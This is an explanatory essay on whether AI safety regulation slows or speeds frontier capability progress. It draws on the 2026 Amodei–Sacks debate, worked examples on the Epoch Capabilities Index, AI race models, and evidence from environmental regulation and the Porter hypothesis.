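# Does imposing safety constraints slow or accelerate AI capability progress?

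## What would it mean for a safety constraint to slow or speed up AI?

A safety constraint is any legal or self-imposed requirement, meant to reduce harm, that limits how developers train, test, release or use an AI system. Capability progress is growth in what the best AI systems can do, whether or not they are on sale. Some people expect constraints to slow this progress, some expect little change in its pace, and others think constraints push developers towards better systems. The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few large companies build.

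Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI "czar", had this argument on X in August 2026. Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a brake, while people outside that circle see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views too simple, because the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks objected to any new agency, which he called a "DMV for AI" after the American motor-vehicle offices known for their waiting lines. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

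Amodei and Sacks are closer than their exchange suggests, since both accept that some rules slow AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei granted in June that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to weigh the trade-offs. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was asking companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. Sacks doesn't object to slowing down as such. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would let the companies do it by themselves and rely on product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline them. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The two differ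 over which rules slow AI, by how much and to whose advantage, and the word "slow" is too vague to settle those questions.

### What a constraint acts on

Some safety constraints apply to training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and it picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and behave safely. A common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers can constrain either stage, for example by filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining text or by later training the model to refuse requests for malware. The alignment tax is the capability, money or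 time a developer loses by making a model safer.

Constraints on release work differently because they don't change what a trained model can do. Under Amodei's June proposal, outside testers would examine every model above a certain size of training run for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. The queues that Sacks fears would keep a model from customers, but they could slow later progress only by reducing developers' income. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay reduces the income that pays for the model.

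That mechanism is plausible, but a blocked release could also speed up work inside the company in the short run, because the computers that would have served the model to customers can be used for research instead. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the same trade-off to slow research. It would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to outside customers.

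Constraints on development limit the research itself. The bluntest is a pause. A compute cap limits the computing power ("compute") that goes into building better models. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. A waiting period bars a company, for a set time, from using a new model to help build more capable ones. The AI Futures Project suggests perhaps nine months. In November, Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, in a passage that Lifland (2026) reproduces in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

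Legal duties such as reporting are the mildest group. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release a model. According to Brookings, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's companion to the June essay, would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Duties like these take staff time but don't restrict training. But a duty to test becomes a constraint on release once a government can act on the result, and Amodei's November text would let the government block training and internal use too. "AI regulation" can mean any of these measures, which is a good reason to take Amodei's "it depends" literally.

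### Level, rate and direction

People say a safety constraint "slows AI" when they mean any of three effects, which have very different consequences. The constraint can lower capability once, after which progress continues at its old pace from a slightly lower level. It can reduce the rate of progress, so that capability falls further behind where it would have been every year. Or it can change the direction of progress, so that developers get better at different things.

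One scale for comparing AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Old tests become too easy and new ones replace them, so no single test covers the whole period. The index therefore uses the results of models that took several of the tests to estimate how hard each test is relative to the others. A model earns a higher score by doing better on harder tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the units are arbitrary. The group set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

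A loss of points on such a scale is easier to interpret as a delay, which equals the number of points lost divided by the number gained per year. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

Suppose safety training lowers a frontier model's score on the index by 2 points. At 14 points a year, the index takes a little over seven weeks to rise that much. If every later model loses the same 2 points, the frontier stays about seven weeks behind where it would have been. Now suppose instead that a rule slows growth by 10%, so that the index rises by 12.6 points a year. The gap then widens over time. After three years it is 4.2 points, which is about three and a half months of progress at the old pace,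 or four months at the reduced pace.

| Effect of the constraint | Loss after 1 year | Loss after 3 years | Loss after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 2 points | 2 points (7 weeks) | 2 points (7 weeks) | 2 points (7 weeks) |
| Complete halt for six weeks, then the old pace | 1.6 points (6 weeks) | 1.6 points (6 weeks) | 1.6 points (6 weeks) |
| Growth 10% slower throughout | 1.4 points (5 weeks) | 4.2 points (3½ months) | 7 points (6 months) |

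The slower growth appears to set capability back the least of the three during the first year, but after about seventeen months it sets capability back more than the 2-point loss does. A temporary halt has the same effect as a one-off loss, provided that work resumes at the old pace.

Converting points to time depends on how fast the frontier is improving. Before reasoning models, it gained about 6 points a year on Epoch's figures, and at that pace the same 2 points would have equaled four months of progress. If progress has sped up, they equal less than seven weeks. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. IFP, a think tank, noted in August that Epoch's data did not yet show a recent speedup, although Anthropic's own benchmarking did. The scores are also imprecise.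 Epoch gives Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in its September data, 162.5 points with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a real 2-point loss could easily go undetected.

Once AI does a good part of AI research, the level of capability and the rate of progress don't stay separate. A model that is 2 points weaker is also a slightly worse researcher, so its successor arrives later or weaker, and a one-off loss starts to compound. Waiting periods act directly on this loop. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. In the median result, full automation of AI research came about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A constraint that only shifted the curve would have delayed both milestones equally. These are medians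 of very wide distributions from the group's own model, so the growth in the delay is more informative than the exact months.

The effect of restricting compute also depends on whether a rule reduces a company's stock of computers or slows the growth of that stock. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. This implies that removing a fixed share of a company's computers should eventually amount to a one-off loss, because the remaining stock can grow as fast as before, whereas slowing the stock's growth slows progress for as long as the rule lasts. The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, which excludes a runaway acceleration from software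 alone. The paper describes this central assumption as contestable.

Constraints that redirect AI work are the hardest to classify as slowing or speeding up AI. IFP proposes that when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move compute and talent to serving customers, new applications, or research that makes further automation safer. IFP argues that this need not slow innovation overall. That may well be right, but it counts the spread of existing AI as innovation. Someone who cares only about what the best model can do would consider the same policy a slowdown. The index would probably show a slowdown too, since it doesn't measure work outside its 41 benchmarks. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute reserved for safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as an extra 5% spent on them directly. Its plan allots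 the same share, 5%, to capability work itself.

Each effect can also run the other way. A safety technique that also makes a model more capable has a negative alignment tax, which is a one-off gain. The Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed regulation leads firms to innovate, would predict faster growth or a better direction. Some claims of acceleration depend on what would happen without the constraint. IFP warns that if serious risks materialise and nobody has prepared, politicians may resort to draconian measures such as a ban on AI data centres. A constraint that delays AI by a few months could leave it further ahead than such a ban would. This argument is difficult to test because nobody can observe whether the ban would have happened without the constraint.

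### One company or the whole frontier

A constraint that slows one company may barely move the frontier. In Epoch's September data, Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by less than a point, or roughly three weeks of progress. Had Anthropic stopped work that day, the frontier would have been delayed by about that long before OpenAI advanced it again. A law that binds every leading company could slow it more, because none of them would be free to take over. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Anthropic favours policies that slow the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Such rules could slow progress at the frontier while the companies behind it catch up.

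Sacks's worry about China is the same question applied to countries instead of companies. Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that in June Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. At 14 points a year, that is 7 to 10.5 points. The lead appears somewhat smaller on the index. Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's September data, came out in mid-July with 157.3 points, a level the frontier's trend line had reached five months earlier. A one-off loss of 2 points would shorten any such lead by seven weeks and no more. If American growth were 10% slower and Chinese growth stayed at 14 points a year, a six-month lead would last five years and a nine-month lead seven and a half.

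Chinese growth might also slow, however. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly concedes that his own company's being ahead "also accelerates the field". To the extent that followers depend on the leader, constraining the leader shrinks its lead less than this arithmetic implies and slows the world's frontier more.

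## Why might a constraint increase innovation?

According to an argument first made about pollution rules, a safety constraint need not make a company fall behind. The standard view in economics, by contrast, is that a rule can never help a company that already chooses the most profitable plan open to it. The rule only takes plans away, so the company either keeps the plan it would have chosen anyway or has to settle for a less profitable one.

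However, that argument is about profit. A company that loses money because of a rule may still do more research than before, if only to comply more cheaply, and some of that research may improve its products.

### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Porter and van der Linde (1995) gave the full case in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They argued that the standard argument against this holds only if technology, products and customers' needs never change. They also argued that companies miss many profitable improvements, because managers have limited attention and incomplete information, and their organisations resist change. Their evidence included Green Lights, a voluntary US government programme that advised companies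 on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before they joined. Because the programme was voluntary, it is better evidence that companies overlook savings than that they need a rule to find them.

On this account, a rule can encourage innovation by drawing managers' attention to waste and making them collect data on it. It also makes investment in cleaner technology less risky and stops rivals from gaining an advantage by delaying that investment. For example, the electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this impossible, but the company eventually switched to a reusable cleaning agent that cut operating costs and raised average product quality.

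Porter and van der Linde also argued that strict rules can cost less, on balance, than lax ones. A company can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter to the end of a pipe, which only adds cost. A strict rule forces it to redesign the process, and the gains from redesign may grow faster than the cost of complying. An AI developer faces a similar choice between blocking dangerous answers with a separate filter and changing how it trains the model.

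*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec et al., 2011) separates three versions of the claim. In the weak version, well-designed regulation leads firms to innovate, whether or not the innovation pays. In the narrow version, flexible rules, which leave the method to the firm, encourage more innovation than prescriptive ones. In the strong version, the innovation often more than covers the cost of complying. Only the strong version contradicts the standard view, and it is the one people usually dispute. None of the three is directly about AI capability. A developer that invents a much cheaper way to filter dangerous answers has innovated, and may have saved money, without making its best model more capable.

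### Why would a profitable innovation need a rule?

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, objected that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. If an innovation pays for itself, a profit-seeking company should make it without being forced. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and that the estimated savings were less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde complained that studies record the cost of an end-of-pipe filter more readily than the gains from a redesign. They have a point, but even savings ten times the estimate would have covered less than a fifth of the spending.

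Porter and van der Linde's better evidence is that rules tend to cost less than industry predicts. Paper companies had expected one set of rules to cost $16.40 per ton, but the actual cost was between $4.00 and $5.50. Even so, the rules weren't free, and Porter and van der Linde conceded that a list of successful cases proves nothing general. One explanation that Ambec and colleagues report would make both sides partly right. The returns to research are very uneven, so a few inventions can pay for a rule many times over while the average one does not. This would explain why case studies, which pick out the successes, show a gain even though national accounts show a net cost.

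Economists have since looked for reasons why firms might not adopt a profitable innovation until a rule requires it. Some point to managers who give too much weight to the present and keep putting off a new process because its costs come before its benefits. Other managers may exaggerate the cost of new technology to head office because they gain from doing so. A rule can overcome either problem, even if regulators don't know which innovations will be profitable. This seems a weak reason to expect faster progress in frontier AI, because developers already search for capability gains as hard as they can. If they overlook anything, it is more likely to be in safety work, which they may see only as a cost.

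Companies' ability to copy each other's research is a more promising explanation because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. Suppose a piece of research costs a company 10, earns it 7, and earns its one rival another 7 because the rival can copy it. A company that does the research alone loses 3, so neither does it. If a rule makes both companies do equally useful research, each spends 10 and earns 14, for a gain of 4. Safety methods that developers publish could fit this pattern. However, the rule has to require research that others can use, rather than paperwork that each company repeats for itself.

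A similar trap can arise when customers can't judge how safe a product is. A hospital that can't tell a carefully tested AI model from a carelessly tested one has no reason to pay extra for the first, so its developer can't recover the cost of the testing. In one model that Ambec and colleagues describe, a minimum standard for the environmental quality of products can leave every firm better off, because none of them would raise quality alone. A safety standard that buyers trust might likewise enlarge the market for AI and bring in money for research. But it could also shrink the market. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on how people use AI can burden model developers too, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting it. Either way, the effect on capability depends on what developers do with the revenue.

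### Moving research from one thing to another

The weak version rests on the idea of induced innovation, which Ambec and colleagues trace to the economist John Hicks in 1932. When something becomes more expensive, companies look for ways to use less of it. A pollution rule makes polluting more expensive, which encourages research on how to avoid it. In theories of directed technical change, inventors choose lines of research according to what each will earn. A rule can therefore increase one kind of research by drawing people and money away from another, an effect economists call crowding out.

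Porter and van der Linde answered this worry by arguing that companies had paid so little attention to pollution that easy discoveries remained, and that environmental spending was a small share of investment in nearly every industry. Easy discoveries may well remain in AI safety too, but safety's share of investment would not be small under a plan like the AI Futures Project's, which reserves a quarter of a company's compute for safety research.

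Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and its yearly progress on the Epoch index is 1.4 points times the square root of the number who work on capabilities. The square root is an assumption used to represent diminishing returns. With all 100 on capabilities, progress is 14 points a year, the recent pace of the frontier. A rule then requires the company to move 19 of them to safety research.

| Capability work done by each safety researcher, compared with a capability researcher | Equivalent number of capability researchers | Progress per year |
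|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (safety work gets in the way) | 71.5 | 11.8 points |
| 0 (no effect) | 81 | 12.6 points |
| 0.2 | 84.8 | 12.9 points |
| 1 | 100 | 14 points |
| 2 | 119 | 15.3 points |

Progress slows when researchers who move to safety contribute less to capabilities than they did before, stays the same when they contribute as much, and speeds up when they contribute more. The AI Futures Project's figure of 5% for 25% corresponds to 0.2. Even when safety research does nothing for capabilities, moving 19% of the staff slows progress by only 10%, because the least productive capability work is cut first. The loss also disappears if the budget isn't fixed. A company that hires 19 new people for safety still gains its 14 points a year and does more research in total.

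The objection of Palmer and colleagues applies again to the last row of the table. If safety work were twice as good for capabilities as capability work, a well-run company would already have moved its researchers. It might not have done so because rivals could copy its safety research. Suppose there are four such companies, and each safety researcher is worth half a capability researcher at home and half at each of the other three. If one company moves 19 people on its own, its progress drops to 13.3 points a year and each rival's rises to about 14.6. If a rule makes all four move 19 people, each company gets the equivalent of 119 capability researchers and advances by 15.3 points a year. This result depends on the companies sharing safety research while keeping capability research secret. If rivals copied capability research just as freely, the rule would slow everyone down.

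A rule may also weaken the incentive it is meant to create. Ambec and colleagues cite a model in which a tighter cap on emissions reduces fossil fuel use so much that companies have less reason to burn the fuel efficiently. A cap on AI sales or use could similarly reduce the reward for improving the remaining products, including their safety.

### Races

Competition gives developers another reason to take fewer precautions than they would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success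 at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds a risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain per unit of safety cut, se/µ, equals the expected loss, 1/n. This gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if the formula exceeds 1.

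With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster four times out of five. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, both choose complete safety.

A binding rule would help both teams in the two-team race. At a safety level of 0.5, each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected value is 0.25. If a rule held both to complete safety, each could expect 0.5. The rule would help even though neither team has overlooked a profitable innovation, because each would like to be careful but would be at a disadvantage if it were the only careful one.

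All of this gain comes from avoiding disasters rather than from better AI. The model can't show whether safety slows development, because subtracting safety from the score builds in that assumption. The score determines who finishes first, but not when. If a higher score also meant an earlier finish, the same rule would delay the winner.

In the model, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds when the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. Transparency rules that reveal how close rivals are could therefore make a race more dangerous, although the model leaves out disclosures about safety itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a similar trap for governments, which remove safeguards for fear that another country will dominate AI. Abiri thinks the security problem is real and calls for stronger regulation.

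### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak AI regulation can be worse for safety than none. The research appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences and was covered in PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (July 2026). It models two companies that work in sequence. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine. Each can pay to improve the product's safety and performance, and they share the revenue, which rises with both. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

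In the paper's simplest case, safety is the only quality that matters. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount it adds. If the two split the revenue equally, the formulas of Laufer and colleagues give these results:

| Minimum level of safety | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
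| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers final safety, even though the companies reach 0.50 without it, because it guarantees the developer that the specialist will make up any shortfall. The developer stops spending on safety, and the specialist does just enough to comply and keeps almost no profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, and the lowest of them reduces final safety by about a quarter. By contrast, a minimum for the developer alone never backfires. With suitable minimums for both, each company can spend more on safety knowing that the other must too, and both earn more than they would without regulation. A promise wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist would gain by breaking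 it once the developer had paid its share.

In a summary for Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure any existing law. The model also leaves out competition between developers, so a developer that neglects safety can't lose the specialist to a rival. It assumes the specialist can fill any gap in safety, but Laufer notes in the same article that such companies cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. If they can't, a developer's neglect would do more damage than Laufer's model implies.

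As in the research-budget example, the effect on performance depends on how safety work interacts with other work. When safety and performance don't affect each other's costs, a minimum level of safety leaves spending on performance unchanged. When safety work makes performance cheaper, both companies exceed the required safety and improve performance. When it makes performance more expensive, they cut back. The paper's formula gives the size of the change for a specialist that only just complies. If the interaction adds 0.2 to the cost of performance for every 1 that performance costs by itself, each extra unit of required safety lowers the specialist's performance by 0.2 units. If the interaction saves 0.2, performance rises by 0.2 units. Laufer and colleagues had to assume this number, which could be positive for one safety technique and negative for another.

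## Did pollution rules make firms more innovative?

Laufer and colleagues had to assume a number for how far safety work helps or hinders other work. Economists have been trying to measure a similar effect of pollution rules since the 1990s, and their answers depend on what they count. Research spending measures firms' effort, patents record some of what they invent, and productivity measures how much they produce with the labour, equipment and materials they use. Broadly, regulated firms do more research on pollution, and their other research suffers little. But American plants under strict air-quality rules became somewhat less productive.

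### Research spending and patents

Karen Palmer, one of the three economists who had objected to Porter's argument, soon tested part of it with Adam Jaffe. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) followed 24 groups of American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They used each industry's spending on pollution-control equipment as a measure of how strict its rules were. When that spending rose by 10%, the amount companies spent on research from their own funds was only about 1.5% higher a year later.

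Industries with high compliance costs do less research than others. Jaffe and Palmer attribute this to high-tech industries, which do a lot of research and have little pollution to control, whatever the rules. To remove permanent differences like this, they compared each industry with itself over time and found that, on average, research rose with compliance costs. The results varied, with research rising clearly in eight of the 24 groups and falling clearly in one. In one group of chemical companies, it rose or fell depending on whether they used the previous year's costs or a five-year average.

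Jaffe and Palmer found no detectable effect on patents. The extra research may have produced little, or patents may have been too crude a measure. The patent office sorts inventions by technology, so a fuel-injection controller invented at a car company counts as electronics. Compliance spending is also a doubtful measure of strictness, since a company that responds badly to a rule spends more than one that responds well. Jaffe and Palmer also couldn't rule out that the new research was "merely an expensive diversion" from more useful work. Because the supply of researchers is roughly fixed in the short run, more research in heavily regulated industries may mean less elsewhere.

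The European Union's carbon market allows a better test because it is a natural experiment, in which a rule applies to some firms but not to comparable ones. Since 2005, large power stations and factories have had to surrender a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU left out smaller installations to limit administrative costs, so two otherwise similar firms can face different rules because one has a slightly larger furnace.

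*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched 3,428 regulated firms with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same countries and industries, with similar ages, revenues and patent records. The two groups also had similar numbers of employees, although the matching did not use employee numbers. The paper then compared how patenting changed in each group between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

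| Estimated effect of the carbon market, 2005–2009 | Low-carbon patents | All other patents |
|---|---|---|
| Extra patents at the matched firms | 84 | 305 |
| Increase at the matched firms | 36.2% | 1.9% |
| Increase across all 5,568 regulated firms in the data | 9.1% | 0.83% |
| Increase in all such patents filed at the European Patent Office | 0.83% | 0.072% |

The right-hand column tests whether low-carbon research crowded out other research. If it had, other patents would have fallen, but they rose slightly. In absolute numbers, they rose by more than low-carbon patents because firms file far more of them. On these figures, the matched firms' total patenting rose by about 2.4%.

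This is good evidence that a rule can redirect research without shrinking the rest of it, but the carbon market was an unusually mild constraint. Permits averaged around €10 a tonne between 2005 and 2009, and the price was near zero for longer than it was near its peak of €30. Firms also received free permits, and Calel and Dechezleprêtre suggest that this windfall may have let them fund research projects they had previously shelved. If so, the free permits kept the rule from displacing other research, and a safety rule without a similar subsidy might not be as harmless. Jens Horbach's review for IZA World of Labor, *Impacts of regulation on eco-innovation and job creation*, reports that a 2009 survey of companies in Germany pointed to a small loss of other in-house research.

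The carbon market also explains very little of the growth in green technology. Low-carbon patenting surged across Europe after 2005, and Calel and Dechezleprêtre attribute about 2% of the surge to the market. Oil prices had risen sharply just before it, as they had before an earlier surge in the 1980s. This is a reason to distrust claims about innovation based on before-and-after counts. Comparing regulated firms with all unregulated firms would have given an estimate of 585 extra low-carbon patents from the market, about three times the 183 implied by the matched comparison. Horbach notes that most studies in this field do not compare similar firms under different rules.

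### Productivity

A firm can patent more while becoming less productive. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) examines total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. It uses nearly 1.2 million annual observations of American plants from 1972 to 1993. The Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on counties where a pollutant exceeds the national limit, and these rules mainly affect plants that emit that pollutant. Greenstone and colleagues could therefore compare the same plant in years with and without the stricter rules, and use cleaner plants to account for changes in the local economy.

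The stricter rules reduced measured productivity at polluting plants by 2.6%, but Greenstone and colleagues think the true loss was closer to 4.8%. They had to measure output by revenue, so a plant that raised its prices to cover the cost of the rules would appear to produce more than it did. The worst-affected plants may also have closed and dropped out of the data. At 4.8%, the rules cost about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

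The effects varied widely by industry. Productivity fell by about 17% at makers of organic chemicals and rose by 2.5% at pulp and paper mills. Rules on carbon monoxide seemed to increase productivity, which Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge is some evidence for Porter's view. But the gain almost vanished when they used a stricter definition of a heavy polluter that left out oil refineries.

They estimated a loss in the level of productivity. The loss builds up over time. In a smaller sample of plants at least three years old, it was 1.7% when they counted only the current year's rules and 3.1% when they also counted those of the previous two years. They did not estimate whether regulated plants went on to improve more slowly year after year. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, a plant needs almost five years to make up even a one-off loss of 4.8%.

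Productivity can fall while green patents rise because pollution control uses resources without adding to what the plant sells. Suppose a steel plant makes 100 units of steel from 100 units of labour, equipment and materials. A rule then requires it to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, and the scrubber and its operators add 3 units of input. Productivity falls by 2.9%, although the plant makes steel as well as before, because cleaner air doesn't count as output. If the company patents a scrubber that needs only 2 units, it has innovated and recovered about a third of the loss, but its productivity is still 2% below where it started. An AI company that runs a separate safety filter alongside its model is in a similar position, since each answer costs more to produce but the model is no less capable.

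Lanoie and colleagues found that regulation increased companies' research spending but had a negative overall effect on business performance, as Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*. This result fits the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, in which rules lead to innovation, and contradicts the strong version, in which that innovation offsets the cost of complying with the rules.

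The strong version has more support in some international comparisons. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises a study that compared changes in the strictness of environmental policy with later productivity growth. Among firms in 11 countries between 2000 and 2009, the most productive fifth gained from stricter policy and the least productive half lost. Across whole industries in 17 countries between 1990 and 2009, stricter policy was associated with a short-term gain in the technologically leading countries and no significant loss elsewhere.

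The industry figures look better than the firm figures partly because weak firms close. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, with productivity of 100 and 60, so the average is 80. A rule lowers each firm's productivity by 5%, and the weaker one goes out of business. The industry's average rises to 95, although neither firm has improved. This can help a country's economy, because workers and capital move to better firms. It wouldn't advance the frontier of AI, which depends on the best company rather than the average one. The gain among the most productive fifth of firms is more relevant. The study attributes it to their better management and greater funds for research, and the leading AI companies have plenty of money. But a firm can be very productive in an established industry without inventing anything new, so these firms are only loosely comparable to leading AI companies.

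Studies of whole countries are also often favourable. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, studied 48 countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that environmental taxes increased productivity and research investment in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. Public spending on the environment reduced productivity in both groups. Fabrizi and colleagues found that stricter policy increased both innovation and exports in OECD countries between 1990 and 2020, most of all in those with polluting economies. But countries differ in so many ways that isolating a rule's effect is much harder than with two similar plants, so I expect the plant-level estimates to be closer to a rule's effect on a given company.

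### Adding the studies together

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis that combines more than 2,000 estimates, from 103 publications, of how environmental regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for plants, firms and industries, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. The closure of weak firms could also produce this pattern.

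Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers and reached a more positive conclusion, that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation, as the idea of induced innovation would predict. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Counting all 161 publications together as evidence for or against "the Porter hypothesis" would therefore combine answers to different questions.

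A statistically insignificant result doesn't mean that a rule has no effect. Greenstone and colleagues could detect a 2.6% loss because their standard error was only 0.6 percentage points. A smaller study with a standard error of 2 points would probably have missed the same loss. The 2,000 estimates are also not all independent, since each publication contributed about twenty on average, presumably often from the same data.

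Publication bias can distort the totals further. Suppose a rule has no effect and 200 researchers study it. By chance, about five will find a significant increase in innovation and about five a significant decrease. If journals mostly publish the increases, readers see a consistent benefit that doesn't exist. Gechert and colleagues examined 24 meta-analyses across economics and found significant publication bias in 17. In 17 of the 24, the corrected effect was also much closer to zero than economists had commonly thought, or had the opposite sign. Their evidence isn't specific to pollution rules. The bias there could run either way, because editors might be just as keen to publish a striking decrease. It is still a reason to give more weight to a few large, well-designed studies than to the number of papers on each side.

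### Flexible and prescriptive rules

Porter expected flexible rules to work best, but most American plants in the Clean Air Act study faced inflexible ones. Regulators generally told them which equipment to install. The plants' loss of productivity is therefore weak evidence about how flexible rules would have affected productivity. The OECD's summary reports that market-based policies, such as taxes and tradable permits, were better for productivity than other rules.

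The evidence on innovation is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues say their results support flexible rules, but they also found that prescriptive regulation had the most consistent and effective influence on green innovation. Fabrizi and colleagues list six studies that support the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis and two that don't. Those two, by David Popp and Margaret Taylor, examine scrubbers at American power plants, where a flexible system replaced a traditional one in 1995.

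Under the new system, power plants traded permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Calel and Dechezleprêtre report that patents for controlling sulphur dioxide then fell steeply, as Taylor found, while Popp found more patents for improving how efficiently scrubbers remove sulphur. Both could happen because permits reward plants for removing more sulphur dioxide than a fixed rule would require, but also let them comply without a scrubber. Suppose a plant produces 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and a rule requires it to remove 90. It gains nothing from a scrubber that removes 95, so it looks for a cheaper one that removes 90. If it instead needs permits that cost $100 a tonne, the better scrubber saves it $500. But many plants didn't need better scrubbers, as early estimates attributed about half of the reduction in emissions to plants that switched to coal with less sulphur.

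The older rules thus look better if we count patents, and the permits look better if we measure how well scrubbers work. But the improvement in scrubbers lasted only for the first few years, and the law also included special rewards for installing them, so the permit market may not explain all of it. Similarly for AI, a rule that required a filter to catch 90% of dangerous requests would encourage cheaper filters, whereas one that charged developers for every failure would also encourage better ones, if someone could count the failures.

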